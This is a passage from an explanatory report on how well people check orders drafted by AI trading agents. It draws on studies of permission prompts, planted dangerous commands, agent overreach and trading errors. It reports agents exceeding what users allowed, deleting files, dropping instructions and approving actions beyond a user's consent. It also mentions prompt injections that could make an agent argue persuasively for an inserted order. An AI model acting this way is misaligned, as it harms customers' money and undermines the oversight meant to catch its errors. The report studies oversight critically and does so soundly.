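Later experiments pointed to two reasons. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner, and they also want stronger evidence before they report a find. Wanting stronger evidence is what an ideal reviewer would do. If p is the share of wrong orders, L the loss from approving a wrong one and K the cost of rejecting a sound one, the ideal reviewer rejects an order only when

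P(what the ticket shows | wrong) / P(what the ticket shows | sound) > ((1 − p) / p) × (K / L)

The factor (1 − p) / p rises from 1 when half of all orders are wrong to 99 when one in a hundred is wrong, so a ticket then has to look 99 times as suspicious to be rejected. An order for 30 shares instead of 25 would pass, but an order forty times too large should still fail. If a customer approves the larger order, it is more likely that they stopped reading before they reached the quantity.

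How much of this applies to order tickets is uncertain. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. Michael Van Wert and colleagues found in 2009 that corrections helped much less in harder searches that resembled real baggage screening. A ticket with half a dozen fields is easier to search than a suitcase. But a customer who approves a market order can rarely take it back, so a broker might do well to wait a few seconds before sending it.

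### A thousand orders, ten of them wrong

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 orders, of which 10 are wrong. Two reviewers each reject 2 per cent of the correct orders, but one rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and the other only 30 per cent.

| Result | Stops 80% | Stops 30% | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders stopped | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong orders missed | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Sound orders blocked | About 20 | About 20 | 0 |
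| Share of rejections that were right | 29% | 13% | None |
| Orders handled correctly | About 978 | About 973 | 990 |

If D is the detection rate and F the share of sound orders rejected, the share of rejections that were right is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

For the better reviewer, the share of rejections that are correct is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0198), or 29 per cent. Even a careful customer is therefore wrong in about seven rejections out of ten, and may reasonably come to see the gate as a nuisance. If the agent improves to one wrong order in 1,000, the share falls to about 4 per cent.

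Counting orders favors having no reviewer because it treats every error as equally serious. When a sound order is blocked, the customer usually just has to request it again, whereas the order for 1,000 shares cost $390 after a small fall in the price. At that loss per mistake, the better reviewer saves $3,120 and the weaker one $1,170, while reading 1,000 tickets at about 8 cents each costs $83. The weaker reviewer is therefore still worth having if blocking a sound order costs less than about $55 on average. The cost is almost certainly below that for a long-term investor, but a day trader who misses a price could easily lose more.

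The two reviewers also differ in more than caution. Signal detection theory measures how well someone tells wrong from sound as

d′ = z(D) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The better reviewer scores 2.9 and the weaker one 1.5. If the better reviewer had merely become more reluctant to reject, a detection rate of 30 per cent would have come with far fewer blocked sound orders, roughly one in 3,000 instead of one in 50. A broker that saw customers miss more mistakes while still rejecting sound orders at the old rate should suspect that they had stopped reading.

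### When the machine can argue

The aid in the flight simulator only issued instructions. A language model can also explain, usually fluently, why its proposal is good.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9 per cent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 per cent. Which was better depended only on the amount invested. For someone paying in 45 units each time, the comparison was

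(45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 against (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8

so the wrong fund cost this person about 3 per cent whatever the market did. Anyone with a calculator could have checked.

Without advice, 64 per cent of participants chose the better fund, compared with 87 per cent after a conversation with a chatbot that promoted it. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 34 per cent chose the better one. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference. Untrained human advisers paid to promote a fund influenced people's choices less in both directions.

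The chatbot picked the better fund 99 per cent of the time when asked neutrally. It gave bad advice because someone had instructed it to. A prompt injection that inserts an order might also make the agent argue persuasively for it, so a customer who asks the agent whether an unfamiliar order is sound has not checked it independently.

People also judge advisers by their manner. In the laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants trusted an extroverted AI adviser more than a conscientious one, even though the extroverted one gave worse advice.

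In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus for performance, and then saw an AI's recommendation. After seeing it, 81 per cent revised their choice, nearly all of them towards the advice, but on average they moved only about halfway. A written rationale made no detectable difference. The experiment took place in spring 2024 with models that are now old, so people may well defer more today. Participants could also compromise, which a plain approve-or-reject ticket does not allow.

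Following some of an AI's advice is useful only if people follow the right parts. Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) could only just tell right suggestions from wrong ones on questions that were hard for the AI. They adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the proposal

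One remedy is to make people form their own view first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing them, click to request them, or wait for them to appear.

These obstacles reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions, but participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least. The poor ratings are a serious problem for a broker because customers who dislike an optional gate can switch it off.

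Deciding before seeing the machine's proposal works against anchoring, the pull of a number or answer a person has already seen. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements from people and an AI was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

When a customer specifies an order, their request already commits them to a size. If they typed "$1,000" and the agent's order has an estimated cost of $40,000, the ticket only has to show the two figures side by side. When the agent chooses the investment, the broker could ask the customer for their spending limit before showing the ticket. This would catch an order that is too large but not a poor choice of investment.

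The pension experiment doesn't show how well this works with money, because no comparison group saw the advice first. All 400 participants chose a portfolio before they saw the advice, which may be why they moved only halfway toward it.

### People also reject good advice

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, because they had seen it make mistakes. This was true even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2018 the same researchers found that people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. By contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it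 came from a person.

The results are compatible if people trust algorithms until they see one fail. A customer who catches an agent's mistake may therefore start rejecting its good orders too. Letting customers edit a draft, as Interactive Brokers does, may make them more comfortable with the agent without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows both failures in one experiment. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and people overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials. In 20.8 per cent of trials they overrode correct advice, and in only 9.7 per cent did they override a mistake. Together they reached an accuracy of

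75 − 20.8 + 9.7 ≈ 64 per cent

which is 11 points below the AI alone. Changing the interface mostly changed how often people agreed with the AI. In one version people accepted more of the correct advice than in another, 77 per cent against 68, but they also caught fewer of the mistakes, 35 per cent against 44.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

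That last finding is the most useful one for order tickets. Customers know better than any agent what they asked for, so asking them to confirm that an order is the one they wanted has a good chance of helping. Asking them whether it is a good investment has a worse chance, since they may have connected the agent because it is better at judging that. A customer who vetoes trades on instinct could end up with a worse portfolio than the agent would have produced alone.

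### Does human approval excuse a system nobody can check?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argued that people cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse. The presence of a person makes a faulty system seem acceptable and lets its makers and the agencies that use it avoid responsibility. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case.

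Some evidence suggests that human involvement reassures people. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare advice from an AI alone with advice over which a banker had the final say. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, although the banker's involvement did not necessarily change its quality. According to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, customers did so because they felt more comfortable with the decision. The same comfort could lead customers to follow bad advice.

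One reply is that Green's argument applies only to bad oversight. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed that an overseer can be effective with enough power to intervene, enough insight into the situation, enough self-control and the right intentions. A customer reviewing a draft order does fairly well by this standard, because the order can't proceed without them and they have good reason to protect their own money. They are weaker on insight when the agent chose the investment, and on self-control by the time they reach their fortieth order.

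Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept much of the criticism of human oversight but want to redesign it around what people can do, with pauses at well-chosen points and training in recognising fatigue. They also warn that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs. A customer who has let an agent price options for a year may be less able to spot a bad spread than on the first day. Their position paper draws mostly on other fields, so we can only guess how quickly an investor would lose these skills.

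Green's remedy doesn't fully fit private brokers, because their customers choose to connect an agent, whereas people don't choose to be subject to a government algorithm. The demand for evidence is easier to apply to brokers. A broker could insert deliberately incorrect draft orders into simulated accounts, where no order can reach the market, and publish the share that customers stop.

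## What has been measured with AI agents?

No published study appears to have tested how people approve securities orders that an AI agent has drafted. The direct evidence comes from other tasks, mostly programming, and detection rates are often low. In the largest experiment, reviewers stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

### How often do users say yes?

In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

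These figures don't prove that people had stopped reading, because most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is a better clue to whether they were reading. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent would do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Some rejections may just be requests for a change. An order ticket is as short and repetitive as a permission prompt, but like a plan, it describes something the customer has an opinion about.

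As of June, 62 per cent of users had either used the mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

Users also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures from February. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. These trends are consistent, because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer object at the prompt and have to watch the agent and interrupt it instead.

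The shift may have causes other than growing trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, cautions that manual approval was the default, so some users may have needed time to configure the product to their liking. People who disliked working this way may also have given up long before their 750th session. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns. This range is close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but the study doesn't show whether the rate rises with experience.

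Watching an agent and interrupting it can work in programming because a task may run for many minutes and the user can often undo a bad step. A trader who only watches will usually notice a mistaken market order only after it has filled.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders with ten mistakes, a reviewer with that detection rate would stop one or two of the mistakes.

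Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides which actions may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. People blocked only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped

(937 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6 per cent

The human reviewer would therefore have added little more than half a percentage point.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, since testers missed about 83 per cent of the commands before they had much time to tire. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "yes" in their own work, or seen little reason to protect a test environment that wasn't theirs. Getting only three order tickets a day therefore may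 not make a customer careful.

The decline is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the comparison is therefore between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and it benefits when its agents run for longer. The experiment is still good evidence that people approve things they shouldn't, though participants were probably more careless than usual because there was no real danger. The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious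 harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the gap may reflect different people or tasks.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A classifier for share orders would have the same difficulty. A customer who approves a $1,000 purchase and then writes "add a bit more" has agreed to buy more, but not to any particular amount. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

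The change now affects more than programmers. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The announcement doesn't explain what happens to a broker's order tool that the customer has left on "Ask each time". Anyone who relies on Claude's prompt as their only confirmation gate should check that it still appears.

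### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people set rules beforehand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each of them supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 served the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach. These 7 included adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

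Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Approving every action.** The participant allowed or refused all 18.
- **AI review first.** A model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- **The participant's own rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

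| Result | Approving every action | AI review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the group with AI review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also predicted that the rules would save time and better match people's stated preferences, but the results supported neither prediction.

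The rules left most decisions to prompts. Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 participants faced a total of 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. In total, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, about 90% of them with a participant's explicit approval.

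It is less clear why this group approved so much more when asked. Part of the reason may be that cautious participants had already chosen "never", leaving mostly permissive ones to answer prompts. This can't explain the whole gap, because even counting everything the "never" rules blocked, 60 per cent of the overreach went ahead in this group, against 40 per cent among participants who were asked about every action. People who had written rules may also have felt that the system was already protecting them and treated the prompts as a formality, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

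Participants also did not always stick to their earlier views. Before the simulated day began, they had said whether the assistant should ever take certain actions. They later received approval prompts for 56 overreaching actions that they had said it should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

Fewer prompts didn't improve decisions in the group with AI review either. The model removed only harmless requests, which should have left people more attention for the rest, but they blocked slightly less overreach than the group that saw every request. The study took about 11 minutes, so approval fatigue had little time to develop, and cutting needless prompts might still help over several months.

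The study has two weaknesses, though both matter less than they might. First, Yan recruited some participants late and assigned them all to the group with rules. In the original randomised sample, the gap between that group and the people who approved every action was even larger, at 25 points, although only 16 people in that sample had written rules. Second, overreach isn't always harmful. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The pattern remains without that action, with approval rates of 32, 40 and 61 per cent.

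A rule such as "never place an order above $1,500" makes a trader's decision in advance, while "ask me about any order above $500" postpones it and is only as good as the answer the trader gives later. Yan's participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so they didn't seem to notice how much this difference mattered.

### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Harm had occurred in 158 of them, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. They found that the AI model contributed to 168 cases, the software around it to 218, and the user's review to 105. Many cases had more than one cause.

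In 80 of the 105 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31 cases, a prompt showed the command but not what it would do. So most of these reports show what can happen when nobody reviews an action, and far fewer show a person reviewing one and missing the problem. One user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

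The reports also include 56 cases in which the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction from the user. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context when the software condensed a long session. A customer whose only gate is the instruction "always ask me before you trade" runs the same risk.

Public reports can't show how common any of this is, because people rarely post about an approval prompt that worked and nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm.

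### What programmers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant approvals cancel out the time an agent saves, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

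People said they checked important requests more carefully. About 77 per cent reported doing so when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent when a request was unexpected.

The respondents probably described themselves too favorably. Anthropic's testers, a different group working under artificial conditions, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes without any visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing these mistakes, partly because they ran only generic checks.

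Traders may also intend to look harder at unusual orders, but they have to read an order to find out that it is unusual.

### Can careless approval make agents worse?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor oversight could also change the agents. As people tire or lose skill, they approve more without checking. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve, and people would then check even less.

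The evidence is much stronger for the first step than for the others.

| Step in the loop | Support |
|---|---|
| Long use of automation weakens checking | Evidence from many fields, though less for lost skills than for reduced attention |
| Approvals from inattentive people feed into training | Argument: developers commonly train on human feedback, but the paper doesn't show that they use permission approvals |
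| Training then favours plans that are easy to approve | Argument by analogy: people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them |
| Easier plans weaken judgement further | Partial evidence from single sessions, none over a full cycle |

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. This shows that a display can raise users' confidence without improving their judgement, though it isn't evidence that training pushes agents to have this effect.

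Mitchell and colleagues reasonably call the loop "potential". They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which they see as weakening a human corrective. This would also weaken the loop, because careless human approvals would count for less. In trading, the loop would require someone to train agents on customers' approvals or on something closely related, such as how rarely customers complain.

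### From code to orders

Three of these studies planted requests that people should have refused, and the share that people did refuse varied greatly.

| Study and arrangement | Requests that people should have refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, AI review first | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, bare prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
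| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People did worst where bad requests were rarest, as the older research on rare targets would predict. The pattern is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways and Yan's two groups don't follow it. But a useful trading agent will make few mistakes, so Anthropic's experiment is the closest to real trading in this respect.

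Hossain and colleagues found that the better result in the last row came with slower decisions, with a median of 33 seconds for the fuller display and 16 seconds for the bare prompt. Reviewers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the fuller display, 86 per cent compared with 92 per cent. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Summarising the consequences may have helped more than listing the same facts in order, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

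Order tickets should be easier to check than commands, since even a programmer can struggle to tell what a long shell command will do. Most investors also approve far fewer orders than programmers approve commands.

Programmers can justify quick approval more easily than customers can, because they can often restore a file from an earlier version. Even so, in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40 per cent of the harms with a known outcome were permanent, though people may be more likely to report permanent losses. A customer can't undo a filled order, only trade back at the current price. That usually costs little on $1,000 of a large company's shares, but it can be expensive for a large order or an option that few people trade. Findings from coding are therefore a poor guide to how carefully customers would check their largest orders, which they have much more reason to read.

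A few studies involve spending, but none involves trading. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, 32 per cent approved a lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Among those whose own rules sent the purchase back to them for approval, 61 per cent approved it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent through simulated everyday tasks, including credit card payments. The study found that they easily misjudged agents whose plans merely seemed plausible.

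Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people how far a shopping agent should go in 270 cases involving clothes and hotels. "Confirm first" was the most common answer. They also cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 per cent would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. People clearly want to be asked, but Yan's participants, who also wanted this, approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

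Measuring how well customers check orders would require following people for several months as they approve trades in their own accounts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes suitable measures but reports no results. Firms would record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They would also test whether reviewers catch planted errors, which software would block before they took effect. Interactive Brokers and Webull already hold agents' drafts on their own platforms, so they could probably calculate most of the timing, edit and rejection figures from existing records.

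## What happens when traders must confirm?

Professional traders have worked with order warnings for decades, and regulators or courts publish the details of serious failures. Their findings on two errors, at Citigroup in London and Mizuho Securities in Tokyo, describe what the traders saw, what they pressed and what eventually stopped the orders.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. An AI agent would make the same mistake if it entered 1000 in the share field instead of the dollar field.

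The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that the trader did check the order, using a field that normally displays the basket's value. The data feed behind that field was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader saw the number they expected and carried on, although other fields on the screen showed the true value.

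A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the warnings that could be overridden, and overrode them without scrolling through the list. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Scrolling down to it would have shown only that the total value "cannot be found", because of the missing data.

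Of the 711 messages, 65 concerned hard limits, which cancelled any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

That click is the most worrying detail for anyone designing an order ticket, because the figure shown was correct, in dollars, and more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader had just dismissed one long pop-up and may have treated the next as part of the same step.

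An algorithm began selling the shares in small slices meant to last all day.

| What happened to the $444 billion basket | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Hard limits cancelled orders for single stocks | $248 billion |
| The trader cancelled orders in response to a warning | None |
| The algorithm's system did not accept orders, because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after selling had begun | $163 billion |
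| Orders were still active when the trader cancelled them | $24.6 billion |

By 09:10, 14 minutes after the first pop-up, Citigroup had sold about $1.4 billion of shares, roughly 24 times what the trader intended. It lost about $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. The staff monitoring the algorithm did not act on 284 alerts about large orders, and a second team sent its warning email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the mistake on a separate risk screen, which showed a large and growing bet in the wrong direction.

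The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Both gave most weight to the lack of a hard limit on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and it would have cancelled every order. The FCA also called the pop-up poorly designed, since a good one should let traders "pause, reflect and appropriately review their trading order". The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

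Eleven days after the error, Citigroup added a limit of $4 billion per basket. That is 69 times what the trader meant to trade, so a tenfold mistake would still pass. A limit for a whole trading desk has to allow its largest legitimate trades, so the desk still depends on someone reading a warning to catch errors below the limit.

### Mizuho's one-yen shares

On 8 December 2005, the recruitment company J-Com began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. An employee of Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share at ¥610,000 but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at ¥1. The order was for 42 times the 14,500 shares J-Com had issued.

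The Tokyo High Court later found that the terminal displayed the warning "beyond price limit" and that the employee pressed Enter twice to dismiss it. The warning was correct, but it concerned the price, not the impossible quantity. Sumida translates and discusses the court's findings in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*.

A colleague noticed the error and sent a cancellation 85 seconds after the order, but it failed because of a fault in the exchange's software. The ¥1 price was below the range allowed that day, so the exchange treated it as the lowest permitted price, ¥572,000. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To All Investors and Concerned Parties* explains that the system could not cancel such an order while still matching it with buyers. The firm tried five more cancellations and three amendments. By 9:33, six minutes after the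 order, Mizuho had sold 43,535 shares, three times the number in existence.

Mizuho then began buying the shares back. An order limit restricted its first purchase to 500 shares, and staff had to use one of the exchange's terminals to buy the rest. Limits that prevent large mistakes can also make them harder to correct. The error cost Mizuho about ¥40 billion and led the exchange's president to resign, according to The Japan Times' *FSA gives Mizuho Securities improvement order for error* (2005).

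When the court divided the loss between Mizuho and the exchange, it faulted Mizuho for having no cap on the number of shares in an order and no second check on warnings. By then Mizuho had promised both in Mizuho Financial Group's *Improvement Measures to Prevent the Placement of Erroneous Orders* (2006). The plan included caps on value and quantity, one of them tied to the number of shares a company has issued. It also required someone other than the person who entered the order to check a warning before anyone could dismiss it. Mizuho planned larger warning windows with an alarm sound too, but these probably helped least, since people get used to such alerts.

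### How typical are these errors?

Both cases show that trained people can dismiss a correct warning about an absurd order, and that a hard limit works even when nobody is paying attention. They don't show how often warnings work, because they became public only after the warnings failed. A trader who reads a warning and corrects the order does not appear in a regulator's notice.

Japan's Financial Services Agency surveyed the industry after the J-Com error. In the resulting *株式等の売買発注管理に係る一斉点検等の結果について* (2006), 222 securities firms reported 14,318 mistaken orders during 2005, or about 26 for every million trades. The rate per order would be higher, because one order can produce several trades. Of these orders, 667 were worth more than ¥100 million, but only one caused a loss that large. Most mistaken orders evidently cost much less than the famous ones.

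At 30 of the 40 firms that reported on desks serving institutions, the person who entered an order could clear a limit or warning without involving a manager. Only 2 of 193 firms allowed this in their retail business. The survey doesn't compare error rates between the two arrangements, so it can't show how much a manager's approval helped.

A private investor has no manager, but one who confirms an agent's order is still checking another party's work. The Citigroup trader who gave the "OK" was reviewing their own entry and looked for the number they had just typed. A customer who asked for $1,000 of shares did not fill in the order, so they have less reason to repeat the agent's mistake.

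### Does friction change how people trade?

Confirmation steps might also affect how often people trade and how much risk they take. Most experiments with trading apps have tested features that encourage trading, not steps that slow it down.

Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues tested four such features for the FCA in a mock trading app with about 10,000 participants (*Digital engagement practices*, 2024). The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, ran a similar trial in which 2,430 people traded with $10,000 of play money (OSC, 2022). The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gamification Revisited* (2024) reports a follow-up trial.

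| Study | Feature added | Number of trades | Choice of investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathergood and colleagues | Frequent push notifications | 11% more | Risky share of trades up 8% |
| Gathergood and colleagues | Points and a prize draw | 12% more | Risky share of trades up 6% |
| Gathergood and colleagues | Flashing prices, or a leaderboard of traders | No significant change | No riskier portfolio at the end |
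| OSC, first trial | Points worth a few cents at most | 39% more | Not part of the reported result |
| OSC, first trial | List of the most traded shares | No increase | 14% more likely to trade popular shares |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Leaderboard | 2.5 fewer per person | Not part of the reported result |

None of the four features in the FCA's experiment made people's final portfolios significantly riskier. The effect on trading also depends on the design, since a leaderboard made no significant difference in one study and reduced trading in another. But notifications seem to affect trading with real money too. Gathergood and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which alerts about 5 per cent price moves increased trading on Robinhood by 25 per cent immediately afterwards.

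An approval request on a phone is also a push notification about a trade. A confirmation gate can only reduce the number of orders compared with an agent that trades on its own. But customers could still place more orders than they would without an agent, because they regularly receive finished proposals, and approving one with a tap is less work than finding a share and filling in an order.

There is less evidence on the effects of removing or adding a step. Kiplinger's *Is Your Investment App Making You Trade Too Much?* describes an experiment in which people invested larger amounts when they could swipe to trade instead of clicking on boxes. It also reports a securities regulator's concern about apps that let customers trade with one click and no confirmation step. The FCA's *Pausing, reading, and reflecting* (2022) tested pauses, called "decision points", before people made high-risk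 investments. The experiment measured how well people understood the risks, not whether they traded less, so it remains uncertain how many trades an ordinary confirmation step prevents.

### Why fewer trades might help

If a gate does reduce trading, some customers will probably be better off. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 66,465 households at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4 per cent a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9 per cent.

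Much of that gap came from commissions, which many brokers no longer charge on shares. But in an earlier study of discount-broker customers, Odean found that, even before costs, the shares people bought earned about 3 percentage points less over the next year than the shares they sold.

In April 2017, Taiwan halved its tax on shares bought and sold within a day, from 0.3 to 0.15 per cent. Chicago Booth's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* reports that day traders with small and medium portfolios earned lower returns despite the tax cut, because they traded more and did worse on each trade. A tax is a different kind of friction from a confirmation button, but the case shows that making trading easier can cost people more than it saves them.

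Later FCA research found that customers of apps with many features designed to engage them had significantly worse returns (Lewis Silkin, *FCA reviews trading apps*, 2025). This evidence is weaker, because people who like to trade a lot may choose those apps.

These findings all concern trades that people chose themselves. An agent that invests $200 in an index fund every month is not overtrading, and a confirmation gate that causes the customer to miss a month does harm. The case for delay is strongest when the agent reacts to news or price moves and the customer has set no limit on how often it can trade.

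### What does waiting cost?

While an order waits for approval, the price moves. The size of a typical move depends on the share's volatility, which is the standard deviation of its returns over a year. If price changes are independent from one moment to the next, the standard deviation over a shorter time t is

σ(t) = σ(year) × √(t / T)

where T is the trading time in a year. American exchanges are open for 390 minutes on about 252 days, so T is 98,280 minutes. For a share with 30 per cent volatility, a wait of ten minutes gives

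0.30 × √(10 / 98,280) ≈ 0.3 per cent
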